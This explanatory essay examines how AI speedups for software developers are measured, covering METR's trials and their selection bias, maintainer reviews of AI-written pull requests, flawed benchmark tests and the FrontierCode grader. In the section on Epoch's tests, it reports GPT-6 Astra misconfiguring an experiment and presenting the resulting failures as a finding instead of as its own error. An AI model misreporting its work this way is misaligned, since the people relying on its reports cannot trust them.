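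Anyone who joined the trial had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. A growing share of developers told METR they didn't want to, even though they could choose the tasks and METR would pay them. One of the original participants was "torn" because they wanted to supply new data but liked using AI. METR concludes that the trial is missing the developers who expect the most from AI.

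Those who did join could still choose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50% of them told METR that they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it, a time ratio of 0.1 by that developer's own estimate. Another said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way, and compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

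Based on its interviews and surveys, METR attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of AI, but it thinks the pay cut probably contributed. Expectations and pay both changed between the trials, so the results cannot separate their effects. Hourly pay compensates people for tasks that take longer. At $50 an hour, a 20-hour task earns $1,000 and a 2-hour task earns $100. If developers still refused the longer version, they presumably wanted more than $50 for an hour of tedious work, and some might have accepted $150.

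Refusing to work without AI is stronger evidence that developers value it than any questionnaire answer, but it is weaker evidence that AI saves them time. AI slowed the group down in the first trial, yet most participants kept using Cursor afterward, and some said it made work easier. Developers could turn down AI-disallowed work because AI makes work easier, even if it doesn't save them time.

Whether the missing tasks bias the result therefore depends on how well developers can tell where AI saves time. They seem able to tell to some extent. In the first trial, AI made little difference to how long they took on the issues where they had forecast the largest savings, and it slowed them down on the others. In the second, tasks on which they had forecast savings of at least an hour took an estimated 12% less time with AI, compared with 5% less for the rest. AI would probably have saved a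 larger share of the time on the tasks they held back than on the ones they submitted.

### How large the bias could be

Randomization cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Let *w* be the share of developers' work that they withhold, measured in the hours it would take without AI. If the submitted work has a time ratio of *R*₁ and the withheld work a time ratio of *R*₂, the ratio for all their work is

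*R* = (1 − *w*) · *R*₁ + *w* · *R*₂

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose developers have work that would take 100 hours without AI. They submit tasks that make up 70 of those hours, and AI shortens them to 66.5 hours (a time ratio of 0.95). They withhold the other 30 hours of work, which AI would shorten to 9 (a ratio of 0.30). The trial would correctly report 5% less time for the submitted tasks, but all the work together would take 75.5 hours with AI, or about 25% less time. In terms of speed, the trial would show developers working 1.05 times as fast with AI, when the figure for all their work is 1.32 times.

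The answer changes a great deal with the two unknowns. In the following table, also invented, the trial always shows 5% less time.

| Share of work withheld | True saving if withheld work has a ratio of 0.60 | If 0.30 | If 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% less time | 12% less | 14% less |
| 30% | 16% less | 25% less | 31% less |
| 50% | 23% less | 38% less | 48% less |

The share of work that developers withhold also limits the bias. If they withhold 30%, the true saving cannot exceed about a third, even if AI finishes the withheld tasks instantly.

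METR's figure of 30 to 50% is the proportion of developers who held back at least some tasks, not this share. A developer who withheld one task in twenty counts the same as one who withheld half. METR's impression is that the selection effects involve a minority of developers and a minority of tasks, which limits the bias. It adds that the developers who stayed away are probably the most active users of AI, who may be the ones of most interest. The same formula applies to them, with *w* as their share of the work.

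An outside reanalysis of METR's public data tried to estimate the bias. Across the whole sample, tasks took 6% less time with AI, with savings of 12% on tasks with larger forecast savings and 5% on those with smaller ones. When the effect of AI was allowed to differ between developers, the developer whom AI seemed to help most took 25% less time. The overall saving came to about 20% under the assumption that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data.

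The analyst chose these assumptions to favour a large speedup and did not offer the result as a best guess. For instance, assuming that half of everything is missing goes well beyond what METR reported. But 20% is not an upper limit, because all the estimates, from 5% to 25%, come from work that developers were willing to do without AI. That work would never include a task like the one with a ratio of 0.1.

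It is also debatable whether such a task should count in full. Under the formula, AI saves 18 hours on it, but a developer without AI might have spent those 20 hours on something more useful. Some participants told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suited agents. For them, adding the withheld work back at its full length would overstate how much AI had increased the value of their work, even if the time ratio were correct.

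### Unfinished tasks and overlapping hours

METR noticed other problems, which it judged less serious than the selection effects. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks for which AI was not allowed, and one finished none of those tasks. In the first trial, developers had left almost equal numbers of tasks unfinished whether or not AI was allowed.

Another invented case shows how far this can distort the result. It has two easy tasks and two hard ones, all of which the developer expected to take three hours. Each condition gets one easy and one hard task:

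| | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-disallowed | 2 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| AI-allowed | 2 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |

The tasks average 4 hours with AI and 6 hours without it, so the true time ratio is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. If the developer abandons the 10-hour task, the average without AI falls to 2 hours and the ratio becomes 2, so AI appears to double the time. Correcting for the developer's forecasts would not help, because the developer expected all four tasks to take equally long.

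Agents also make it hard to measure how long a task took. Some developers told METR that they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. When developers run several agents at once, the way they count time can determine whether the result is a speedup or a slowdown. Suppose a developer spends an hour directing three agents, which each resolve a different issue. Each issue took 60 minutes if the developer counts from start to finish, but 20 if they divide the hour evenly among the three. If each issue would have taken 40 minutes without AI, the ratio of time with AI to time without it is 1.5 by the first method and 0.5 by the second.

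Finally, some developers said their finished work was different with AI. They might write more tests or documentation, or accept code of a different quality. Comparing completion times therefore misses part of the effect, and METR's brief account doesn't indicate whether the differences mostly favoured AI.

### Why the estimate may not be a lower bound

METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers' productivity. The absence of some developers and tasks supports this, because it would tend to hide a speedup, but other factors could exaggerate one.

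Motivation is one possible source of bias. A developer who finds working without AI painful may do it slowly or put it off. By late 2025, this was at least as plausible as the possibility that developers in the first trial had tried harder when working without AI.

Trials can also overstate the benefit of AI because developers have lost practice at working without it. The essay *Cyborg evals* argues that nearly all software engineers now depend so heavily on language models that, without them, they would be much slower than engineers were before such models existed. In its hypothetical example, a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 takes them 20 hours without AI today. If the same task now takes 8 hours with AI, a trial would find a time ratio of 0.4, although people are no faster than they were in 2024.

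Such a result would accurately describe what would happen if developers lost their tools tomorrow, but it would be the wrong measure of how much faster software development had become since AI arrived, which is what forecasts of AI progress need. The essay's hours are hypothetical, and METR's trial does not show how much skill its participants had lost.

The difficulty also arises outside programming. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run randomized trials of how much AI improves human performance. The interviewees said that shifting baselines and changes in users' skills make the method harder to apply. A trial takes months, and by the end both the tool and the people using it may have changed.

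### Designs that could replace the trial

METR has proposed six other ways to study productivity. Each avoids some of the second trial's problems at a cost.

| Design | What it would improve | What it would lose or leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people might accept the rules and keep to them | A short experiment covers little of a developer's normal work |
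| Fixed tasks set by the researchers | Participants cannot withhold tasks | Participants no longer work on projects they know |
| Each developer works entirely with AI or entirely without it | There is less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse to take part, and the trial is less able to detect an effect |
| Records of normal work, such as commits and agents' transcripts | Nobody has to give up AI | People who use AI differ from those who don't |
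| Questionnaires and studies of how people spend their time | They can cover work that people won't do without AI | People must guess how long work would have taken without AI |
| Tests of agents working alone | They need no developers willing to work without AI | They do not measure the time people spend directing and checking agents |

Higher pay is the simplest remedy, and it would also help show how much the pay cut contributed to the refusals. But it is unlikely to work for everyone, because a rate that satisfies the average participant could still be too low for the developers who benefit most from AI.

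Assigning each developer to a single condition would require many more participants, because differences in speed between developers would add noise to the comparison. Randomizing tasks instead lets METR compare the same developer's work with AI allowed and with AI disallowed.

Records of normal work are plentiful. METR mentions that Claude Code writes about 4% of all commits on GitHub, but that figure measures how much people use an agent, not how much time they save. Transcripts, which record what a person asked an agent to do and what it did, contain more detail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists automated analysis of transcripts as one alternative to the trial. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its research notes, describes one such analysis, by Amy Deng, of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff.

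Deng's title describes the result as an upper bound on productivity gains, and there are good reasons to treat estimates from transcripts that way. Transcripts show only the part of the job that people chose to give to an agent, which is likely to be the work it does best. Nobody would have done some of these tasks by hand, so an estimate of the hours saved can include hours no one would have spent.

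METR also surveyed technical workers in 2026, but their answers still relied on guesses about working without AI.

Bowley goes too far in doubting that anyone can design a practical controlled experiment now that everybody uses AI. Many people who won't give up AI for half their work might give it up for an afternoon, and an experiment that compares two AI tools doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

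*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes something between the two. Researchers would estimate how long a set of tasks would take a person without AI, then time people doing them with the latest model. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code), which the essay estimates would have taken someone 80 hours in 2022. For 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI, it estimates that testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times that with experts in a valuable field. It also suggests having two or three engineers do each task.

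No participant would have to work without AI, but the measured gain would depend on estimates of how long the tasks would take without it. If the estimate for the interpreter is 80 hours but it would really have taken 50, a person who builds it in 2 hours with AI is 25 times as fast, not 40. Comparing successive models on the same tasks avoids this problem. If people take 2 hours with one model and 1 hour with the next, they work twice as fast with the second, however long the tasks would take without AI.

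### The November 2026 pilot

METR tried such a comparison in a pilot experiment, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a short program that gives an already trained AI model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active human time.

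This arrangement removes several of the second trial's problems. Participants cannot hold back tasks, because there is only one. None of them has to work without AI, so the heaviest AI users have less reason to decline to take part. The finished work is easy to compare, because a faster script is better and a computer can time it. Counting active human time settles how to treat the hours when an agent is working and the person is not.

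METR measured how long participants with Fable 5 took to match the performance that those with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours. It did not measure time to completion, as the earlier trials had, because a script can nearly always be made a little faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours, so the reported speedup is 1.8 times (8 / 4.4), or 45% less human time.

The figure measures how fast people reached a particular level, and is a poor guide to how much better their final scripts were. Progress on this kind of task often slows as the easy improvements run out. In an invented example, people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 22 in the first 4.4 hours, then needed the rest of the day to reach 20. If people with Fable 5 reached 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, their speedup would be 1.8 times, but their scripts would be only 2 minutes faster than the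 Opus 4.6 group's at that point. With steadier progress, the same speedup would mean a much larger difference between the scripts.

Counting only active human time also leaves out time spent waiting for the model. A newer model may work alone for longer between instructions, in which case the person's hours fall by more than the time until the script is ready. Active time is the right measure for someone who can do other work while waiting, but it is less suitable for someone who needs the result quickly.

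Since both groups had AI, 1.8 is not comparable with the results of METR's earlier trials. The gain from having Fable 5 instead of no AI at all is a product of two numbers:

speed with Fable 5 relative to no AI = 1.8 × speed with Opus 4.6 relative to no AI

In the pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, but the pilot did not measure how much Opus 4.6 changed their speed compared with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made no difference on this task, Fable 5 would make people 1.8 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled their speed, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.84 times their normal speed, as the tools of early 2025 did to METR's first participants, the figure for Fable 5 would be 1.5. A series of such comparisons could track progress from one model to the next, but measuring the total gain would require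 at least one comparison with unaided work.

The study also covers a single task, which favours AI in some of the same ways as the early Copilot exercises. The goal is clear, a computer can check the result, and no maintainer has to approve the code. METR calls the study a pilot of the method and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

Evidence from ordinary work suggests that a better model matters less than benchmark gains imply. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and developers who had used it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, for about two and a half weeks. Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, Hua found that the developers' merge rates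 barely changed. Five model upgrades in 2026 did not reliably increase merged work either, while starting to use a coding agent at all was associated with a far larger rise.

Hua's study did not assign models at random, and it compared Fable 5 with a later version of Opus than METR did, so the gap in ability may have been smaller. It also measured a different outcome, merged pull requests, which depend on reviewers as well as authors. A few weeks may be too short for slower coding to reduce the amount of work that projects accept.

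## Passing the tests and being fit to merge

The inference from benchmark scores to faster programmers starts from the premise that code which passes the tests resolves the issue. But maintainers may refuse a change that passes because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or ignores the project's conventions, and they may accept one that fails a badly written test. A benchmark score can therefore be wrong in both directions:

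share fit to merge = share that passes − share that passes but is unfit + share that fails but is fit

If the grader passed as many unfit changes as it failed fit ones, the score would be right on average, even if the grader misjudged many changes. METR has run two studies of AI-written changes that pass the tests but may be unfit to merge, and OpenAI has looked for tests that fail good code.

### Eighteen issues from the developer trial

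In August 2025, METR gave an AI agent 18 issues from two projects used in its first developer trial. Fifteen came from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python library for testing software. METR's *Research Update* describes the agent as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold. The agent received a working copy of each project from before the human fix and never saw the tests. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to fix each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

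The agent passed all the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with an interval from 19% to 57%. METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human's fix on GitHub. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that none was mergeable as it stood, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Share of the 11 changes that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
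|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors of formatting or typing (labelling what kind of data a function handles) | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor quality, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of these five faults. Most of these faults would be easy to fix individually, but a mergeable change must have none. Apart from errors in the core function, the faults were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed, so test results did little to predict the other faults.

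One of the issues called for a function that cuts text between visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several symbols stays whole. The human version doesn't check its inputs. The agent's version checks that the input is text and the positions are whole numbers, and it adds a separate helper function. The maintainers' tests never supply the wrong type of input, so a reviewer would have to decide whether those checks belong in the project.

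The result of zero out of 15 is less conclusive than it sounds. Even if half of all passing changes were fit to merge, there would be about a 6% chance that none of four passing changes were. The reviewers also worked for METR rather than for the projects, and knew that an AI had written the code. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and better instructions might have prevented some faults, such as missing documentation. The reviewers guessed that the passing changes needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work.

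### Maintainers review 296 AI changes

METR addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing framework pytest. The three projects are among the twelve in SWE-bench Verified and supply 95 of its 500 issues. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names the study's four researchers, two of whom, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, had also led the developer trial.

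The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By METR's counts, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes and did not tell the maintainers who had written what, although some may have guessed from the style. They either accepted each pull request or asked for changes and gave their main reason. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

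The maintainers worked without their projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them that the code had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This helped the AI, because every passing change in the earlier study had too few tests.

The main analysis treats every change that failed the benchmark's tests as unfit to merge. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 issues. The maintainers would have accepted a failing change for only one of those issues.

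### Why a raw 34% counts as 50%

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the 47 human-written changes, even though the projects had already merged all of them. Many of the rejected changes were close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. METR takes this to suggest that the last step of acceptance depends partly on the reviewer's taste.

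A raw acceptance rate would therefore hold AI to a standard that the projects' own code often fails to meet. METR corrects for this by dividing by the human rate:

adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%, meaning that they accept its changes half as often as the human ones.

This correction can make the AI's rate too high or too low. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accepted 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, a raw rate of 34% would mean that only about 41% of the changes were good, so the adjusted figure of 50% would be too high. But maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes from their own project's history and accepted them more readily, which would make the baseline too high and the AI's adjusted rate too low.

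The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes. Sampling error alone gives it an interval of roughly 55% to 81%, so a raw 34% could correspond to anything from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty.

### A gap of 24 points

On average, the five models' adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues. Maintainers accepted changes for about 21% of the issues, or about 31% after adjustment. In METR's summary, roughly half of the changes that pass the tests would not be merged, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing.

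The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. One maintainer judged all the pytest changes, so the pytest figure may reflect that person's strictness as much as the quality of the code.

Most of the AI's rejected changes were not near misses. The results were much the same when METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of human changes met that lower standard.

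The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests: it did not properly resolve the issue, it broke something else, or it was of poor quality. If a change does not resolve the issue, the tests have missed a functional error, whereas code rejected only for its quality does work.

The balance between these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing changes. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more successful with maintainers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many issues where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains were mostly in code quality, and METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. A model can therefore improve without raising its merge rate, by writing code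 that works but needs tidying where an older model's code failed.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automated grader and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact lengths are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks and its time estimates are broad ranges. METR considers only the large difference between the two horizons robust.

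The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after review. METR therefore does not present the gap as a limit on the models' abilities, and thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems. The study also used only one scaffold and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is strong evidence that benchmark scores overstated how much mergeable code the agents of 2024 and 2025 produced unaided, but weak evidence about the size of the gap for late-2026 models.

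### Are merge rates rising more slowly?

If the gap between benchmark scores and merge rates is growing, rising scores increasingly overstate progress. METR fitted a straight line to the five models' results by release date and found that adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 points slower to 1 point faster.

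The result also depends on which data are included. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates appeared to rise faster than benchmark scores. METR calls the evidence for a slower rise in merge rates weak, which seems right.

Even a reliable difference in points would be easy to misread. Suppose half of passing changes are fit to merge, whatever the benchmark score. If the score rises from 40% to 60%, the merge rate rises from 20% to 30%. The score has gained 20 points and the merge rate only 10, but both have grown by half, and passing code is as likely to be mergeable as before.

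The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further and argues that merge rates had not improved since early 2025. It compares three descriptions of METR's data: a gentle upward slope, a single step up followed by a flat line, and a line that is flat throughout. To test each one, the author left out one language model at a time, fitted the description to the others and used it to predict the missing merge rate. The flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the slope. The post concludes that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

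The data cannot support that conclusion. With only five models, a flat line often predicts well because it has fewer parameters to estimate. Each model was tested on 95 issues, so each adjusted merge rate has a chance error of about 6 percentage points. Given that error and the models' release dates, a flat line would usually predict better than a slope even if the true rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points between the first model and the last. The test therefore can't distinguish slow or moderate improvement from none. It also ranks the flat line above the step, although the author thinks there may have been a real improvement in late 2024.

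Readers commenting on a copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong raised other objections. One pointed out that METR had mixed flagship models with mid-range ones, which could hide a trend. The same reader said that most people had noticed a jump in quality around Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were both too recent for the study. Another thought that scaffolds had improved more steadily than models. These are impressions, but Entropic Thoughts also acknowledges that the data stop at Sonnet 4.5 and that a later jump is possible.

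### Tests that fail good code, and answers seen in training

METR's figure for the gap would be too high if the grader had failed many changes that were fit to merge. OpenAI's February 2026 audit gives some reason to suspect this. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

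A model could follow a problem's description exactly and still fail its tests. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, such as using the function name `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description left out. For instance, one SymPy problem describes one bug, but its tests come from a human change that fixed three.

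The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models tended to fail them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. That is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

These findings are hard to compare with METR's check, in which the grader had wrongly failed a change on one issue in 27. OpenAI looked for tests that could fail a good solution, while METR asked whether particular failed changes, not chosen at random, were good enough to merge. Even an error rate much higher than the one in METR's check would leave a substantial gap. About 44% of the AI changes in METR's sample failed the tests. If a fifth of those had been fit to merge, the merge rate would rise by about 9 points and the gap would fall from 24 to 15. The gap would close completely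 only if more than half of the failed changes were mergeable.

Seeing the answers in training can instead inflate a model's scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark's problems, over up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much in the clearest cases.

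Training exposure can also hide faulty tests. One Django problem requires the setting `edit_only`, which its description does not explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI reports that the model solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. Passing such a problem may show only that the model memorized a detail it could not have inferred.

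The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, because a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. That is a reason to check OpenAI's findings, but its examples include its own model, and readers can inspect the quoted problems and tests.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. In the eight months before the withdrawal, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review.

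Some of these tasks have overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. Others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks, where passing is weak evidence of code quality. OpenAI says the problem arises partly because developers wrote the tests to check a particular change, after discussions that the model has no access to.

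### FrontierCode: grading for mergeability

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build an automated grader that tests whether code is fit to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks from projects they work on, spending over 40 hours on each task, and specified what a solution must do before they would merge it.

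Some of these criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. The rest concern less serious matters, such as readability. The score for each attempt is:

- 0 if the solution fails any blocking criterion;
- otherwise, the total weight of the criteria it meets ÷ the total weight of all criteria.

Grading is automated, so maintainers do not read each model's code. Tests check what the code does, and other programs check its format and whether it changes more than it should. If the agent wrote its own tests, the grader also runs them on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes before the fix has not detected the problem. A language model checks style by comparing the code with the maintainer's written criteria. Another can adapt the tests to fit a solution, so that good code does not fail over details such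 as names. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than on SWE-Bench Pro, but this figure comes from Cognition's own analysis.

One FrontierCode task asks for a function that every warning in a program must use. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. The task's author made this a blocking criterion, so the solution scores zero, although a contributor could fix it quickly after a reviewer's comment. Like METR's maintainer study, FrontierCode evaluates only the first submission, without the revision that normally follows.

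In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version. On average, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a description mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent is expected to fix both. Scores dropped for every model in Cognition's comparison, including these six:

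| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

In November, Anthropic reported that its newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in its comparison. This is an average score, not the share of solutions fit to merge. Because no attempt can score more than 100%, at least 49.1% of attempts must have met every blocking criterion. If those attempts earned 90% of the available points on average, the share would be about 55%, and the other 45% or so would have failed something that a maintainer considered essential.

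The scores also suggest that models are still getting better at writing mergeable code. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports scores on FrontierCode 1.1 of 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53.3% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. These scores don't show whether merge rates are rising as fast as ordinary benchmark scores, because FrontierCode's criteria differ from a maintainer's judgement.

FrontierCode, as Lu and colleagues describe it, has no human baseline like METR's. A baseline could greatly change how its scores are interpreted. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found cases that the original changes had missed. If some of the merged human changes would also fail the blocking criteria, the score of 49.1% may be closer to the standard of ordinary contributors than it appears.

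Cognition sells coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in the results. In September it advertised SWE-2 as scoring within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at 64% lower cost. A month later, it published SWE-2's much lower score on version 2.0, which put the model behind Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon. SWE-2 had beaten both on the older version. Its score may have dropped because Cognition had tuned it to tasks like the older ones. But Kimi K3, the model Cognition developed SWE-2 from, lost almost the same number of points, so both may simply be weaker on larger jobs.

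Lu and colleagues said Cognition had no plans to release the tasks, to keep models from training on them. Keeping the tasks private also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the criteria are fair. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates that version "Not enough info". Artificial Analysis provides a second source of scores for version 2.0. Its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* include its own implementation, with three attempts at each of 132 tasks, though the tasks still come from Cognition.

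### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI applied a similar standard to a wider range of work by testing whether models could do its employees' jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements that Epoch would expect a human employee to meet, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

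The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing an employee, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. All the work would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models rather than an error in its experimental setup. A test that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report could have missed that error.

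Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that led its general index of AI capabilities.

This is evidence that strong benchmark results do not guarantee finished work, even with the best models of late 2026. But the tasks come from one small organisation, and only some involve code, so the results cannot be used to update METR's 24-point gap. The selection of tasks also makes complete failure more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining set will always make AI look less useful than it is across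 all of Epoch's work.

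## How a slowdown and rising benchmark scores can both be true

An agent's code can fall short of a maintainer's standard and still save time if repairing it is quicker than writing it by hand, and code that is ready to merge can save no time if the maintainer would have finished sooner alone. The gap between passing tests and being fit to merge therefore explains only part of the conflict between METR's trial and the benchmark scores of early 2025. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025), a talk by one of the trial's authors, compares what counts as success on a benchmark and in a trial. A correct answer counts on a benchmark however quickly a person could have produced it, while in a trial the work has to take less time with AI than a particular person would have needed without it.

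### Three explanations

When METR published the trial in July 2025, it offered three ways to reconcile the slowdown with high benchmark scores and users' enthusiastic reports. The trial may understate what AI can do, the scores and reports may overstate it, or all three may be accurate, but for different tasks.

Willison and Anthony both stressed how much depends on the user's method, and they come closest to the view that the trial understated what AI can do. Benchmark scores usually come from agents whose makers have worked to get good results from the model. The developers in the trial had half an hour of training and a tool that generated little text, so they may have missed much of what the models could do. Becker and colleagues accept part of this argument and also note that people who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part.

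Benchmarks may overstate AI's abilities because of how companies train models. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark, and companies use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for each answer marked correct. Models may then improve most on the part of the work that benchmarks can measure. METR (2026) writes in a note on the limits of time horizons that a benchmark could avoid this only by being more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve. METR had already suggested in August 2025 that automatic scoring contributed to the conflict between benchmark scores and the trial's results. Two critics go further. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark results reveal almost nothing about real work, and Naam (2026) compares such results with data from inside AI companies in *The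 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

Becker and colleagues' discussion fits the "different tasks" explanation best. They write that their result is consistent with substantial speedups in small new projects or unfamiliar code. On this view, both the trial and the benchmarks measured correctly. A benchmark task comes with a fairly complete description, and the score doesn't depend on how well a person would do the task without AI. The trial's issues depended on unwritten knowledge, and the developers working without AI were experts who already had that knowledge.

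These explanations can all be partly true, and the last two are easy to confuse. Grading the benchmark's own tasks more strictly helps to separate them. If the score drops, the original score overstated what the model could do. If the score holds up but the model does badly on other tasks, the benchmark's tasks differ from those.

### When it pays to try an agent

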